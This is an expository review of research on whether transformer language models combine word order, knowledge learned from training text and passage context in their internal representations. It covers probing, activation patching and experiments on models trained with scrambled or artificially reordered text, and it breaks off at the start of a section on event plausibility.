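# Do Language Models Combine Word Order, Training Text and Context in Their Internal Representations?

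## What would count as combining several sources of information?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, using an automatic procedure that adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's predictions come close to the actual words. The best-known models share one design, the transformer. Its basic form had hardly changed between 2018 and 2023, when Chang and Bergen surveyed the field in *Language Model Behavior*.

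Readers use several kinds of evidence, or cues, to work out what a sentence means. In "The chef chopped the onion", word order marks the chef as the agent (the doer) and the onion as the patient (the thing affected), because an English active sentence normally names the agent first. General knowledge about chefs and onions leads to the same reading. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, separated the two cues by swapping the nouns. "The onion chopped the chef" contains the same words, so only their order shows that the onion is the agent. People can work this out, though theories of human comprehension differ on how they weigh the cues. Whether a trained model does anything similar depends on what happens between its input and its output, and on what counts as combining.

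### How a transformer builds its hidden states

A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("preposterous" may become "prepo", "ster" and "ous"). For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of numbers set during training. Much of the early evidence on this subject came from BERT (Google, 2018) and the small version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), which both use lists of 768 numbers. The embedding of "onion" is the same in every sentence, so at this stage it can reflect only how the word is used across the training text.

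The basic transformer design does not track word positions. Without position information, a transformer that draws on all the words at once would compute the same numbers for "onion" in "The chef chopped the onion" and in "The onion chopped the chef". Designers therefore supply the positions separately. BERT and GPT-2 add a second learned list of numbers to each embedding, with a different list for each position. Other models encode the distance between each pair of words instead, and many recent ones do this efficiently with rotary embeddings. With either method, the model's computations for "onion" differ depending on whether it is the second word or the fifth.

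The numbers then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT and small GPT-2 and 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The list that the model holds for a word at a given layer is the word's hidden state. Each layer adds to it and does not overwrite it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel, and these are the only components that move information from one word to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the calculation. From the state of the current word *i* a head computes a list called the query. From the state of every word *j* that it can draw on, it computes a key and a value. It multiplies query and key together entry by entry, sums the products, and scales the result; a function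 called softmax turns these scores into weights *a* that are positive and add up to 1. The head's contribution to word *i* is then the weighted sum of the values:

output for *i* = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) × value(*j*)

Training determines which words receive high weights. For example, a head might match a verb's query strongly with the noun just before it, adding to the state of "chopped" the information that "onion" precedes it.

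The feed-forward block works on one word's state at a time. Each of its many units responds to some pattern in the state by adding a fixed list of numbers to it. Researchers compare this to looking up a memory by its key. For example, if a state represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the block can add the information that the bridge is in San Francisco, even if the text never mentioned the city (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

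The words an attention head can use depend on the kind of model. A masked model such as BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, so the state at "onion" can reflect the whole sentence. GPT-2 and most current systems are next-word models, which learn to predict each word from the words to its left. In "The onion chopped the chef", their state at "onion" reflects only "The onion". The conflict between word order and plausibility can appear only from "chopped" onwards, so an experimenter who examines only the state at "onion" will miss it.

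After the last layer, the model converts the final state into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

### Three sources of information

Word order reaches the hidden states through position information and the attention heads that use it. The regularities of the training text, including which events are likely, are stored in the weights, which are the same for every input. The earlier text of the passage arrives through attention, so a preceding paragraph about a cartoon kitchen run by vegetables can change the hidden state of "onion" for as long as that paragraph remains in the input. These sources overlap somewhat, because a model also has to learn from its training text that English puts the agent first. Only the particular order of the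 words comes from the sentence being read.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how cues are weighed. Suppose that the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion", in no order, favour the chef as the one who chops by 9 to 1. Suppose also that the order of an active sentence favours the first noun as the agent by 99 to 1, whatever the words are. The two odds can then be multiplied.

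In "The chef chopped the onion", both cues favour the chef, word order by 99 to 1 and the words themselves by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 99 × 9, or 891 to 1. In "The onion chopped the chef", the cues conflict. Order favours the onion by 99 to 1 and the words favour the chef by 9 to 1, which leaves odds of 99 ÷ 9, or 11 to 1, for the onion. Earlier text would add another factor. If the cartoon kitchen made the onion five times likelier to be the one with the knife, the odds for the onion would rise to 55 to 1.

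The figure for the words has a rough counterpart in real data. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took verbs with their subjects and objects from natural sentences, removed the grammatical markings, shuffled the order and asked people which noun was the agent. English speakers chose correctly about 89% of the time, which is odds of roughly 8 to 1, and Russian speakers about 87%. These are averages over many sentences, and the odds for a single sentence can be anywhere from even ("Ray helped Lu") to overwhelming. Mahowald and colleagues concluded that grammar is needed to find the agent in at most 10–15% of such clauses. A language model that ignored word order could therefore score close to 89% on a test of finding the agent in ordinary English sentences.

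### What the rival hypotheses predict

In three simple accounts of its behaviour, a model uses only the words, uses only the grammar, or weighs both. The table applies the invented odds to each account and adds a sentence whose words favour neither noun.

| Hypothesis | "The chef chopped the onion" | "The onion chopped the chef" | "The lawyer saved the author" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the words count | chef, 9 to 1 | chef, 9 to 1 | even |
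| Only grammar counts | chef, 99 to 1 | onion, 99 to 1 | lawyer, 99 to 1 |
| Both are weighed | chef, 891 to 1 | onion, 11 to 1 | lawyer, 99 to 1 |

When the cues agree, all three accounts predict the chef, so a high score on such sentences does very little to distinguish them. The conflicting sentence identifies a model that relies on the words alone. Grammar alone and weighing the cues both predict the onion, so the experiment can only distinguish them by measuring how strongly the model favours the onion.

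A wrong answer on the conflicting sentence also doesn't prove that order has no effect. A model could use both cues but give the words too much weight. If it in effect counted the evidence from the words three times, the odds for the chef would be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. Order favors the other answer at 99 to 1, so the combined odds would still favor the chef by about 7 to 1. The example with the lawyer and the author distinguishes this model from one that uses only the words, because this model would pick the lawyer and the other would have to guess.

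### Integration, and cues that are merely present

Integration means that one internal representation depends jointly on several cues. This is a stronger condition than all the cues being present somewhere in the hidden state. Suppose that in "The onion chopped the chef", the words favor the chef as the one chopping by 9 to 1, while the order favors the onion by 99 to 1. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so if evidence for the chef is positive, the words contribute about +2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9) and the order about −4.6 (minus the natural logarithm of 99). If a hidden state holds these two numbers in separate places, both cues are present but not integrated. If it instead holds their sum as the single number −2.4, which is odds of 11 to 1 for the onion, the model has integrated the cues at that point.

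A transformer can produce either arrangement, because its components all add their outputs to the same list of numbers, the hidden state. When a feed-forward block and an attention head add to the same direction in the hidden state (the same weighted combination of its numbers), their evidence sums. Their evidence stays separate if they add to different directions, until a later component uses both.

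### The tools

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose not to ask a chatbot questions such as who chopped whom, because a correct answer also requires the model to handle the question, and because a model can produce the right answer by a shallow shortcut. Researchers who study internal states mostly rely on four methods.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's hidden states. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2 on the states of 864 subject nouns and 864 object nouns, then tested it on nouns in unexpected roles. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. A probe can learn a task by itself, so careful studies compare it with a control,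 such as a probe trained on scrambled labels.

Hidden states can also be compared without a classifier, by computing the cosine similarity of the states for two sentences, *a* and *b*. This is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Denning and colleagues compared "The lawyer saved the author" with "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same agent in a different form, and with "The author saved the lawyer", which has the same form with the roles reversed. If roles shape the states more than form does, the passive should be closer to the original. Before comparing the states, they rescaled each number by its average and spread over a large collection of sentences, because a few units with very large values can otherwise dominate the result.

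In an intervention, the experimenter changes an internal state and observes the output. The most common kind, activation patching, replaces a state the model computes for one text with the corresponding state from another. For example, the experimenter might take a state from "The chef chopped the onion", insert it while the model processes "The onion chopped the chef", and check whether the model now continues "The one holding the knife was the" differently. A finer version replaces only the part of the state that lies along one direction. Replacing a state with zeros or adding random noise is simpler, but it can put the model in conditions that never arise in normal use.

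Comparisons of sentence probability look only at the output. A next-word model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word given the words before it:

P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the preceding words, so unexpected words have high surprisal. Researchers usually compare pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect, called minimal pairs, and count how often the model gives the better sentence a higher probability. This test shows what affects the model's output, but not which internal state is responsible.

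### Four tests of increasing strength

The weakest claim worth making, and the easiest to establish, is that information about a cue can be read out of the hidden states. This implies little about whether the model combines that cue with others. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes on six open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes then separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in established English benchmarks better than the models' own sentence probabilities did, but were worse than those probabilities at separating plausible from implausible sentences. Similarly, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes fitted on plausible sentences lost on average only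 1.06 percentage points of accuracy on implausible ones. Grammaticality can therefore be read out of these models in a way that hardly depends on plausibility. This does not rule out that the models combine the two elsewhere in the same states, because training a probe on grammaticality favours the direction that best predicts it, and a direction that mixes in plausibility would predict it less well.

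Integration requires joint dependence, meaning that the same internal quantity depends on both cues. To test for this, an experimenter varies one cue while holding the other fixed, then does the reverse, and checks whether the quantity changes both times. Swapping the nouns in "The chef chopped the onion" changes only the order. Replacing "chopped" with "upset" in "The onion chopped the chef" keeps the order but makes the onion a natural subject. A quantity that tracks who the agent is should respond to both changes. The experimenter also has to check that the model does the adding, because a probe that found +2.2 in one place and −4.6 in another could add them itself. Attention head outputs are better evidence of this, since the model computes them before any probe is applied.

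The third test is whether the model uses the state, and it requires an intervention, because a state can depend on both cues without affecting what the model does next. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation between states and labels. Beckmann and Queloz describe stronger evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers found a direction that responded to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images, and that responded most strongly only when the bridge was the topic. When they fixed the direction's value at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its own physical form by describing itself as the bridge. For the onion and the chef, the corresponding result would be that changing only the integrated quantity reverses the model's account of who did the chopping.

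The last test is whether the result holds across sentence constructions. A model could pass all the other tests on active sentences by treating the first noun as the agent, but that rule fails on "The onion was chopped by the chef". The first noun there is the patient, and "was" and "by" have to cancel the usual advantage of coming first. On the invented odds, a model using the rule would still choose the onion as the agent, at 11 to 1. A model that took the construction into account should favour the chef by 891 to 1, as it does for the active sentence.

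## When does word order matter to a language model?

In 2021 a team at Facebook AI Research and McGill University trained language models on text whose words they had shuffled. After some further training on ordinary sentences, these models scored almost as well as normal ones on most of the standard tests of the time. A model trained only on scrambled English has no obvious way to learn that the agent comes first in an active sentence, so either the tests hardly depended on word order or the models had learned it from another source.

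### Training on scrambled text

Developers usually train a model such as BERT in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to fill in hidden words across a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns one task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, from a much smaller set of labelled examples. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) scrambled the word order of the pre-training text but not of the fine-tuning examples. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with 125 million parameters, and text from the English Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

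The basic procedure moved every word of a sentence to a new place, so "The chef chopped the onion" might become "onion The the chef chopped". Words stayed within their sentence, so the model could still learn which words tend to occur together. Three milder versions joined randomly chosen runs of two, three or four words into blocks, then scrambled the blocks along with any leftover words. With blocks of four, "The chef chopped the onion quickly" could become "quickly The chef chopped the onion", which keeps the order that shows who chopped what.

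For comparison, the team trained an ordinary model on the same text. They also trained one on normal text without position information, so it processed each sentence as an unordered bag of words. They trained another on words drawn at random from the whole collection in proportion to their frequency, so words appeared together only by chance.

The table gives the scores on six tasks after fine-tuning. They are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, where the score is 100 times the correlation with human judgements.

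| Task | Normal text | Every word scrambled | Blocks of four scrambled | No position information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 91.3 | about 91 | 91.4 | 87.8 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 93.8 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 83.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 86.1 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 63.4 |
| The same question, with far fewer training examples (RTE) | 73.6 | 68.5 | 70.9 | 54.8 |
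| Do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same? (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 52.5 | 31.1 | 35.3 | 2.4 |

On the tasks scored by accuracy, the fully scrambled model averaged only 3.3 points below the normal one, and the model with blocks of four averaged 1.3 points below. The model that had learned from randomly drawn words averaged 18 points below. Most of pre-training's contribution to these scores therefore came from learning which words tend to occur together. The acceptability task shows the largest loss, but the normal model's score on it varied by 21 points between runs, so the size of that loss is very uncertain.

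A model could also have learned about word order during fine-tuning, where the sentences were normal. Sinha and colleagues tested this by scrambling the fine-tuning examples too, then evaluating the models on normal sentences. Accuracy on the duplicate questions barely fell, and models still got above 80% on film reviews and on MNLI. Performance fell most on acceptability, RTE and PAWS. So models need almost no word order information to do well on some of the standard tests, and for the others they had learned much of what they needed during fine-tuning.

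The damage was much clearer in tests that involved no further training. In one, the model has to choose between the singular and plural form of a verb when another noun stands between the verb and its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The normal model chose correctly 91.2% of the time, the fully scrambled model 59.0%, and the one with blocks of four 66.9%. Guessing would give 50%. On a set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the gap was 88.1% to 70.7%. A third set, in which random words had replaced the originals, showed no real difference, and even the normal model scored only 68.7% on it.

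Probes gave much more favorable results. Sinha and colleagues trained probes to recover each sentence's grammatical structure from the hidden states, and measured the share of words that the probe attached to the right partner. On one collection of English web text, the probes scored 80.4% on the normal model's states, 78.0% on those of the model with blocks of four, and 74.2% on those of the model trained on randomly drawn words. Nothing in that last model's training text could have taught it grammar, so the probe itself must have learned a good part of the task.

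A model trained on scrambled text might be able to work out the original order, but Sinha and colleagues argue that it could recover only the most *likely* order. If the original sentence were "The onion chopped the chef", a model that unscrambled it by likelihood would produce "The chef chopped the onion". Because the same words can form more than one sentence, unscrambling is also hard to score as a test. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each of which has a single correct order.

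### What scrambling leaves behind

The scrambled text retained more order than it appeared to. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) tested the models that Sinha's team had trained for information about word order. They took the final-layer states of two words from an ordinary sentence and trained a linear classifier to tell which came first. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time on the normal model's states, 66.0% on those of the fully scrambled model, and 50.4%, which is chance, on those of the model without position information. With 10,000 examples, the figures were 80.4%, 71.8% and 50.2%. Ravishankar and colleagues concluded that it does not seem to matter whether a model learns its positions from natural or scrambled text. That conclusion is too strong, since the classifier was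 9 to 16 points more accurate on the normal model, but the scrambled model's states clearly contained information about position.

They traced this to three ways the scrambling leaked information about order. The largest leak arose because Sinha and colleagues had scrambled whole words before the software split them into tokens. "Preposterous" might land anywhere in its sentence, but "prepo", "ster" and "ous" still appeared together and in order. This consistently rewarded the model for learning when two tokens were adjacent. Ravishankar and colleagues then trained small models on 100,000 sentences, scrambling the text before the split for some and after it for others. The models whose text was scrambled before the split had a much more regular pattern in their position embeddings, the lists of numbers a model learns for each position.

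Chance also preserves some order, particularly in short sentences. If *n* words are shuffled at random, the probability that a given word still comes directly before its original neighbour is 1/*n*, which is one in four for a four-word sentence and one in twenty for a twenty-word sentence. Sentence length is the third source of information about order, because some words tend to appear in short sentences ("thank", as in "thank you") and others in long ones. To test this, the team generated artificial text by drawing words at random. The position embeddings showed a pattern only when short and long sentences drew on different vocabularies.

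A model can learn to use positions from these leaks, though they would not teach it that English subjects come before their verbs. Fine-tuning on normal sentences can then build on this ability to use positions. Ravishankar and colleagues added position embeddings to the model pre-trained without them, just before fine-tuning. Its scores improved only on MNLI, where adding random noise had the same small effect. Learning to use positions during pre-training would explain why the scrambled model did so much better than the model without positions, even though neither had learned English word order by then.

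They also gave the models harder tests. The fully scrambled model lost only 1.75 points on average on two of them, a reading comprehension task and a task of choosing the more plausible cause or effect. On six others it lost 8.1, and the model without positions lost 19.8. One of the six was the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Sid and Mark are equally likely to explain theories, so the reader needs the word order to tell that Sid did the explaining. The normal model scored 73.5%, while the fully scrambled one, at 62.9%, did no better than the one without positions, at 63.1%.

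The training task itself may be part of the reason why masked models can do without order for so long. Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, studied this with sentences from an artificial grammar, for which they could calculate the true probability of each missing word. They did so once given the remaining words in order (*p*ₒ) and once given the same words without order (*p*ᵤ). They then measured how far apart the two distributions were:

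D = Σ *p*ₒ(word | context) × log [ *p*ₒ(word | context) / *p*ᵤ(word | context) ]

In the invented sentence "The ___ chopped the onion", "chef" is a good guess for the missing word whether or not the other words are in order, so D is close to zero. In "The ___ chopped the ___", word order still makes "chef" more likely than "onion" in the first gap, say with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without word order, the model can't tell the two gaps apart, so each word gets 0.5. D is then 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37.

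Lasri and colleagues found the same pattern in their artificial language. The two distributions were close when they hid one word and moved apart as they hid more. A BERT model without position information did about as well as a normal one at filling a single gap, but fell behind as the number of gaps grew. Their language had a fixed word order, unlike any natural language, so the size of the effect may not carry over to natural languages. BERT-style training usually hides about 15% of the tokens, which leaves most of each sentence visible.

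### Learning a disordered language

A next-word model has no access to the words that come later, so it should depend on order more. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch on systematically altered English. They were responding to Noam Chomsky and other linguists, who had argued that language models reveal nothing about language because they learn impossible languages, which no human could learn, as easily as human ones. They altered the text of BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million English words chosen to resemble what a child hears and reads, and trained five models on each altered language.

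The alterations ranged from severe to slight:

- a different random scramble for every sentence;
- a fixed scramble that depends only on the sentence's length, so that all sentences of twelve tokens, for example, follow the same pattern;
- a fixed scramble within windows of three, five or ten tokens;
- all the even-numbered tokens first and then all the odd-numbered ones;
- a reversal of the whole sentence, or of everything after a marker placed at random;
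- a verb marker, showing singular or plural, that comes four tokens or four words after the verb.

The last of these requires a rule based on counting, and linguists commonly hold that no human language has such rules.

Kallini and colleagues scored each model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, on new sentences in its own language. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random scrambles produced the highest perplexity, followed by fixed scrambles of whole sentences and then by scrambles within windows, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Ordinary English always had the lowest perplexity. The reversed languages were much closer to their English control, and the languages with delayed markers nearly matched theirs. Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models favour languages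 in which words that predict each other are close together. Unlike scrambling, reversal keeps neighbouring words together.

The models trained on delayed markers learned where a marker should appear, but they gave it a lower probability than the control model gave the ordinary marker. The researchers then used activation patching, replacing the state computed for a singular subject with the state computed for a plural one, to see whether the model would now predict a plural marker. Up to about the third layer, the patch changed the prediction only when applied at the subject's position. In later layers, it changed the prediction when applied at the last token before the marker. All the models showed this pattern, so GPT-2 handled the unnatural rule with the same mechanism as the natural one but took longer to learn it.

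The fixed scrambles matter most to the argument. *Anything Goes?* (2025), which reuses them, points out that they are reversible, so every scrambled sentence still contains all the information of the original. A learner with no preference for human-like order should therefore learn the scrambled language just as well, but GPT-2 did not. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extends the test, again with GPT-2, from English to Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. According to its subtitle, the models "Fail to Distinguish the Possible from the Impossible", so the preference that Kallini and colleagues found may be partly specific to English.

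Larger models handle regular changes to word order better. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters on similar languages. The table shows how many per cent higher each model's perplexity was on the altered language than on its English control.

| Altered language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
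|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scramble | 83.9 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Fixed scramble | 58.3 | 36.6 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Even tokens, then odd | 30.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Every regular alteration harms the largest model less than the smallest. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that larger models rely less on sentence structure and more on meaning. A simpler explanation is that the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they were fine-tuned on the altered languages. They could learn to decode each altered language as a code for English, whereas the models of Kallini and colleagues had to learn the language from scratch. The effect of size is also not very smooth. Among the Qwen models, the penalty from a fixed scramble stayed at about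 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion.

The random scramble is the only one that models cannot decode, because it has no rule to learn. The damage it did increased with model size, from 33.6% to 39.3% within the Qwen family and from 88.2% to 91.8% between the two Llama models. The larger models made more use of word order when it was intact, so losing it hurt them more.

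Results on other languages suggest that the kind of disorder matters more than the amount. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) reports that irregular word order makes a language harder for models to learn, while reversing its sentences makes little difference. How much disorder hurt learning depended less on whether a language's word order was free or fixed than on its vocabulary, including how much of a text its most common words cover and how complex its word forms are.

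### How often the words alone are enough

Scrambling a sentence would do little harm to a model's performance if the words alone usually revealed the meaning. Mahowald and colleagues tried to measure how often they do by showing people sets of words such as "chewed bone dog" and asking them to click on the doer of the action. Participants identified it correctly about 89% of the time. In most versions, the researchers mixed in easy items to catch people who were guessing. They ran the experiment four times in English, keeping the answers of 329 participants, and once in Russian with 79.

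Average accuracy in the four English experiments fell between 88.0% and 89.7%, but accuracy varied widely between items. In three of the four experiments, at least half the items were clear enough from their words that every participant who saw them answered correctly. On about 5% of items, most people chose the wrong noun.

Animacy, whether a noun refers to a living being, accounts for much of the difference. People did best when the subject was animate and the object was not ("guys cooked food"), and worst when it was the other way round ("shops have owners"). Sentences with two animate nouns were harder than those with two inanimate ones, since either noun could be the subject, as when Petrarch meets Laura. An animate object hurt performance almost twice as much as an inanimate subject.

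These figures understate how rarely English depends on order, because the experiment left out pronouns. About 85% of the English clauses that the researchers first collected contained one, and many English pronouns show their role by their form ("I" or "me", "they" or "them"). In a sample of 169 such clauses, the pronoun settled the matter in 66%. Mahowald and colleagues assumed that people would guess the rest as well as they guessed clauses with two nouns, and combined the three groups:

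0.88 × 0.15 + 1 × 0.66 × 0.85 + 0.88 × 0.34 × 0.85 ≈ 0.947

On this estimate, word order is redundant in nearly 95% of English transitive clauses. The figure for Russian is about 98% when its case endings are restored. These estimates cover only one verb with its subject and object. The relations among the parts of a long sentence would be much harder to guess without grammar. However, earlier text in the passage, which participants did not see, would often help.

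A simple computer program can do the same. Mahowald and colleagues represented each word by a fixed list of 300 numbers that reflects its use across Wikipedia, joined the lists for the verb and the two nouns, and trained a small neural network to identify which noun was the subject. Across 30 languages the median accuracy was 87%, ranging from 65% on a collection of simplified Chinese to 99% on a Hungarian one. The network received words in their original forms, so the endings helped it in languages such as Hungarian. Still, it did about as well as the English and Russian speakers without any information about word order.

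This redundancy fits the results on scrambled text, but it isn't the whole explanation, because tasks such as recognising duplicate questions rarely depend on who did what. Fine-tuning on normal sentences also contributed, since scores dropped when the fine-tuning examples were scrambled.

A model trained on normal text may still need word order even when other features of the language make it partly redundant. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tests two multilingual masked models, mBERT and XLM-R, on filling in missing words. On sentences in normal order, they found the right word 44% and 33% of the time. Full scrambling brought both close to zero in every language, including Russian, where case endings should have preserved much of the meaning. The endings helped a little but did not make up for the lost order. Scrambled sentences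 are also unlike anything these models met in training, and the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar input from the effect of losing word order.

### Telling subjects from objects, layer by layer

We can isolate the contribution of word order only in the few sentences where the words themselves suggest the wrong grammatical roles. Papadimitriou and colleagues built the probes mentioned in Section 1 for this purpose. They trained them on nouns from treebanks, which are collections of sentences in which linguists have marked the grammatical relations. Each probe was a small neural network with 64 hidden units that gave the probability that a noun was a subject.

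The researchers trained one further probe on the nouns' embeddings alone, before the model adds any information about position or context. This probe can learn only what role a word usually plays. They counted a noun as a typical subject, like "chef", if the probe gave it a probability above 0.5 of being a subject, and as a typical object, like "onion", if the probability was below 0.5. This let them sort the nouns in their test sentences into those playing their usual role and those playing an unusual one. All the test sentences in this first experiment were natural. A natural sentence can still have both its nouns in unusual roles, as in "The onion made the chef cry".

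The probes were accurate in every layer for nouns in their usual role. When a noun was in an unusual role, the probes in BERT's early layers mostly assigned it the role that the word normally plays. Their accuracy on these nouns rose gradually through the first half of the network, and they reliably identified the actual role only from the middle layers onwards. Results for GPT-2 were similar.

The improvement might still have come from the other words. In "The onion made the chef cry", the verb phrase suggests that the onion is the cause, whatever the order. So in a second experiment the researchers searched the treebanks for clauses whose subject and object were both nouns, and swapped them. Both nouns had to be singular or both plural, so that the verb still agreed, and the researchers left out nouns that were part of a longer name or compound. The two versions of each sentence therefore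 differ only in word order.

The probes from the first experiment, which were not trained on swapped sentences, classified both versions with high accuracy in BERT's later layers. The probability they assigned to a word depended on whether it was in subject or object position, even though the other words in the sentence were the same. In these layers, word order overrode the grammatical roles that the words alone suggested.

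The model's internal states could have recorded only how early each word comes in the sentence, which would let a probe call early nouns subjects and late ones objects. The third experiment tested this by training and testing new probes on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places, which kept each noun's rough position. The new probes remained accurate for nouns in their usual role but were close to chance at every layer for nouns in unusual roles, so rough position was not enough to identify those roles.

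Moving words by two places can remove the evidence for each noun's role. "The chef chopped the onion" can become "The chopped onion chef the", where the onion now comes before the chef and no reader could recover the roles from the order. The experiment therefore shows that exact order carries the information, but it does not test how well BERT copes with a mild disturbance. A probe that went only by a noun's usual role would get every one of these nouns wrong, by definition, so a score near 50% means that something else in the states, perhaps the other words or some remnant of order, counteracted the usual role's influence without overcoming it.

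Together, the three experiments show that a noun's representation in the later layers depends on both the word and its position in the sentence. Integration requires this kind of joint dependence, but some of the combining may have happened in the probe rather than in the model.

Averaging over all nouns would have hidden most of the improvement on nouns in unusual roles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine nouns in ten play their usual role and that the probe classifies 95% of them correctly at every layer. For the remaining tenth, suppose that accuracy is 20% in an early layer and 80% in a late one. The overall score is then 87.5% early (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20) and 93.5% late (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 80). The 60-point rise on the unusual nouns raises the overall score by only 6 points, and a researcher who saw only the averages would probably conclude that BERT represents grammatical roles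 well from the start. Similarly, if a model trained on scrambled text scores a few points lower on average, the difference may come from large drops on a small share of cases.

Newer models show a similar progression from words to order. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, including BERT-style models, GPT-2 and recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They measured how closely the distances between sentences in one model match those in another. For one model they computed the distances between all pairs of normal sentences, and for the other the distances between normal sentences and altered ones. If the alteration doesn't affect the second model's representations, the two sets of distances should match as closely as before.

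With normal sentences on both sides, the agreement near the end of the network was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing the sentences in different words lowered it only to 0.44. Scrambling the original words lowered it to 0.22, hardly better than the 0.21 for a shuffled list of the content words. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences agreed with the normal ones nearly as well as intact sentences did, and better than paraphrases did. The effect of scrambling then grew through the middle layers.

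Swapping the subject and object, as in "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the agreement between models at any depth. This is compatible with the results on swapped sentences in BERT because the two experiments measured different things. Papadimitriou and colleagues probed the state of a single noun for one property. Wu and Khosla averaged the states of all the words in a sentence and measured only whether models agree on the resulting distances. A difference confined to two nouns can easily disappear in such an average. A whole-sentence representation may also record who did what to whom much more weakly than the state of each noun does.

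## What does the training text teach about likely events?

Even a model that has learned only which words tend to occur together has learned something about the world, since chefs, knives and onions appear in the same sentences partly because they are found in the same kitchens. But word co-occurrence isn't enough to distinguish "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher". A model can identify the second as unlikely only if it has also learned which participant usually does the buying and combines this with the word order.

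### How predicting words can teach events

Training lowers a model's average surprisal, so the weights come to reflect anything in the text that helps to predict a word. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the fragment "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy". People wash both hair and cars, but the mention of shampoo makes "hair" a much better guess than "car". A model that makes this guess has learned from text alone that people usually use shampoo on hair.

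Facts about whole classes of nouns are the easiest to learn this way. The subject of "bought" is nearly always a person or an organisation, and a large body of text contains thousands of examples with different nouns. A model can learn to expect a subject that can act, and apply this even to nouns that did not appear before "bought" in its training text. Linguists call such a requirement a selectional restriction. "The laptop bought the teacher" breaks it, and a next-word model can detect this as soon as it reaches the verb.

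Boys can tutor and nannies can have tutors, so "The boy tutored the nanny" is odd only because nannies tutor boys far more often than boys tutor nannies. To learn this, a model needs evidence about that combination of people and action, and few texts mention either event. People also don't write about events as often as they happen. They leave out ordinary events and report unusual ones, which researchers call reporting bias. Kauf and colleagues suggest that models may therefore give unlikely events almost the same probability as likely ones, while impossible events are rare enough in text for models to give them low probabilities.

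### Impossible events and unlikely ones

The team tested this on models trained only to predict words, not to act as chatbots. The 2023 version of the study covers BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and MPT (30 billion). It uses 1,215 pairs of sentences, in which one sentence is more plausible than the other.

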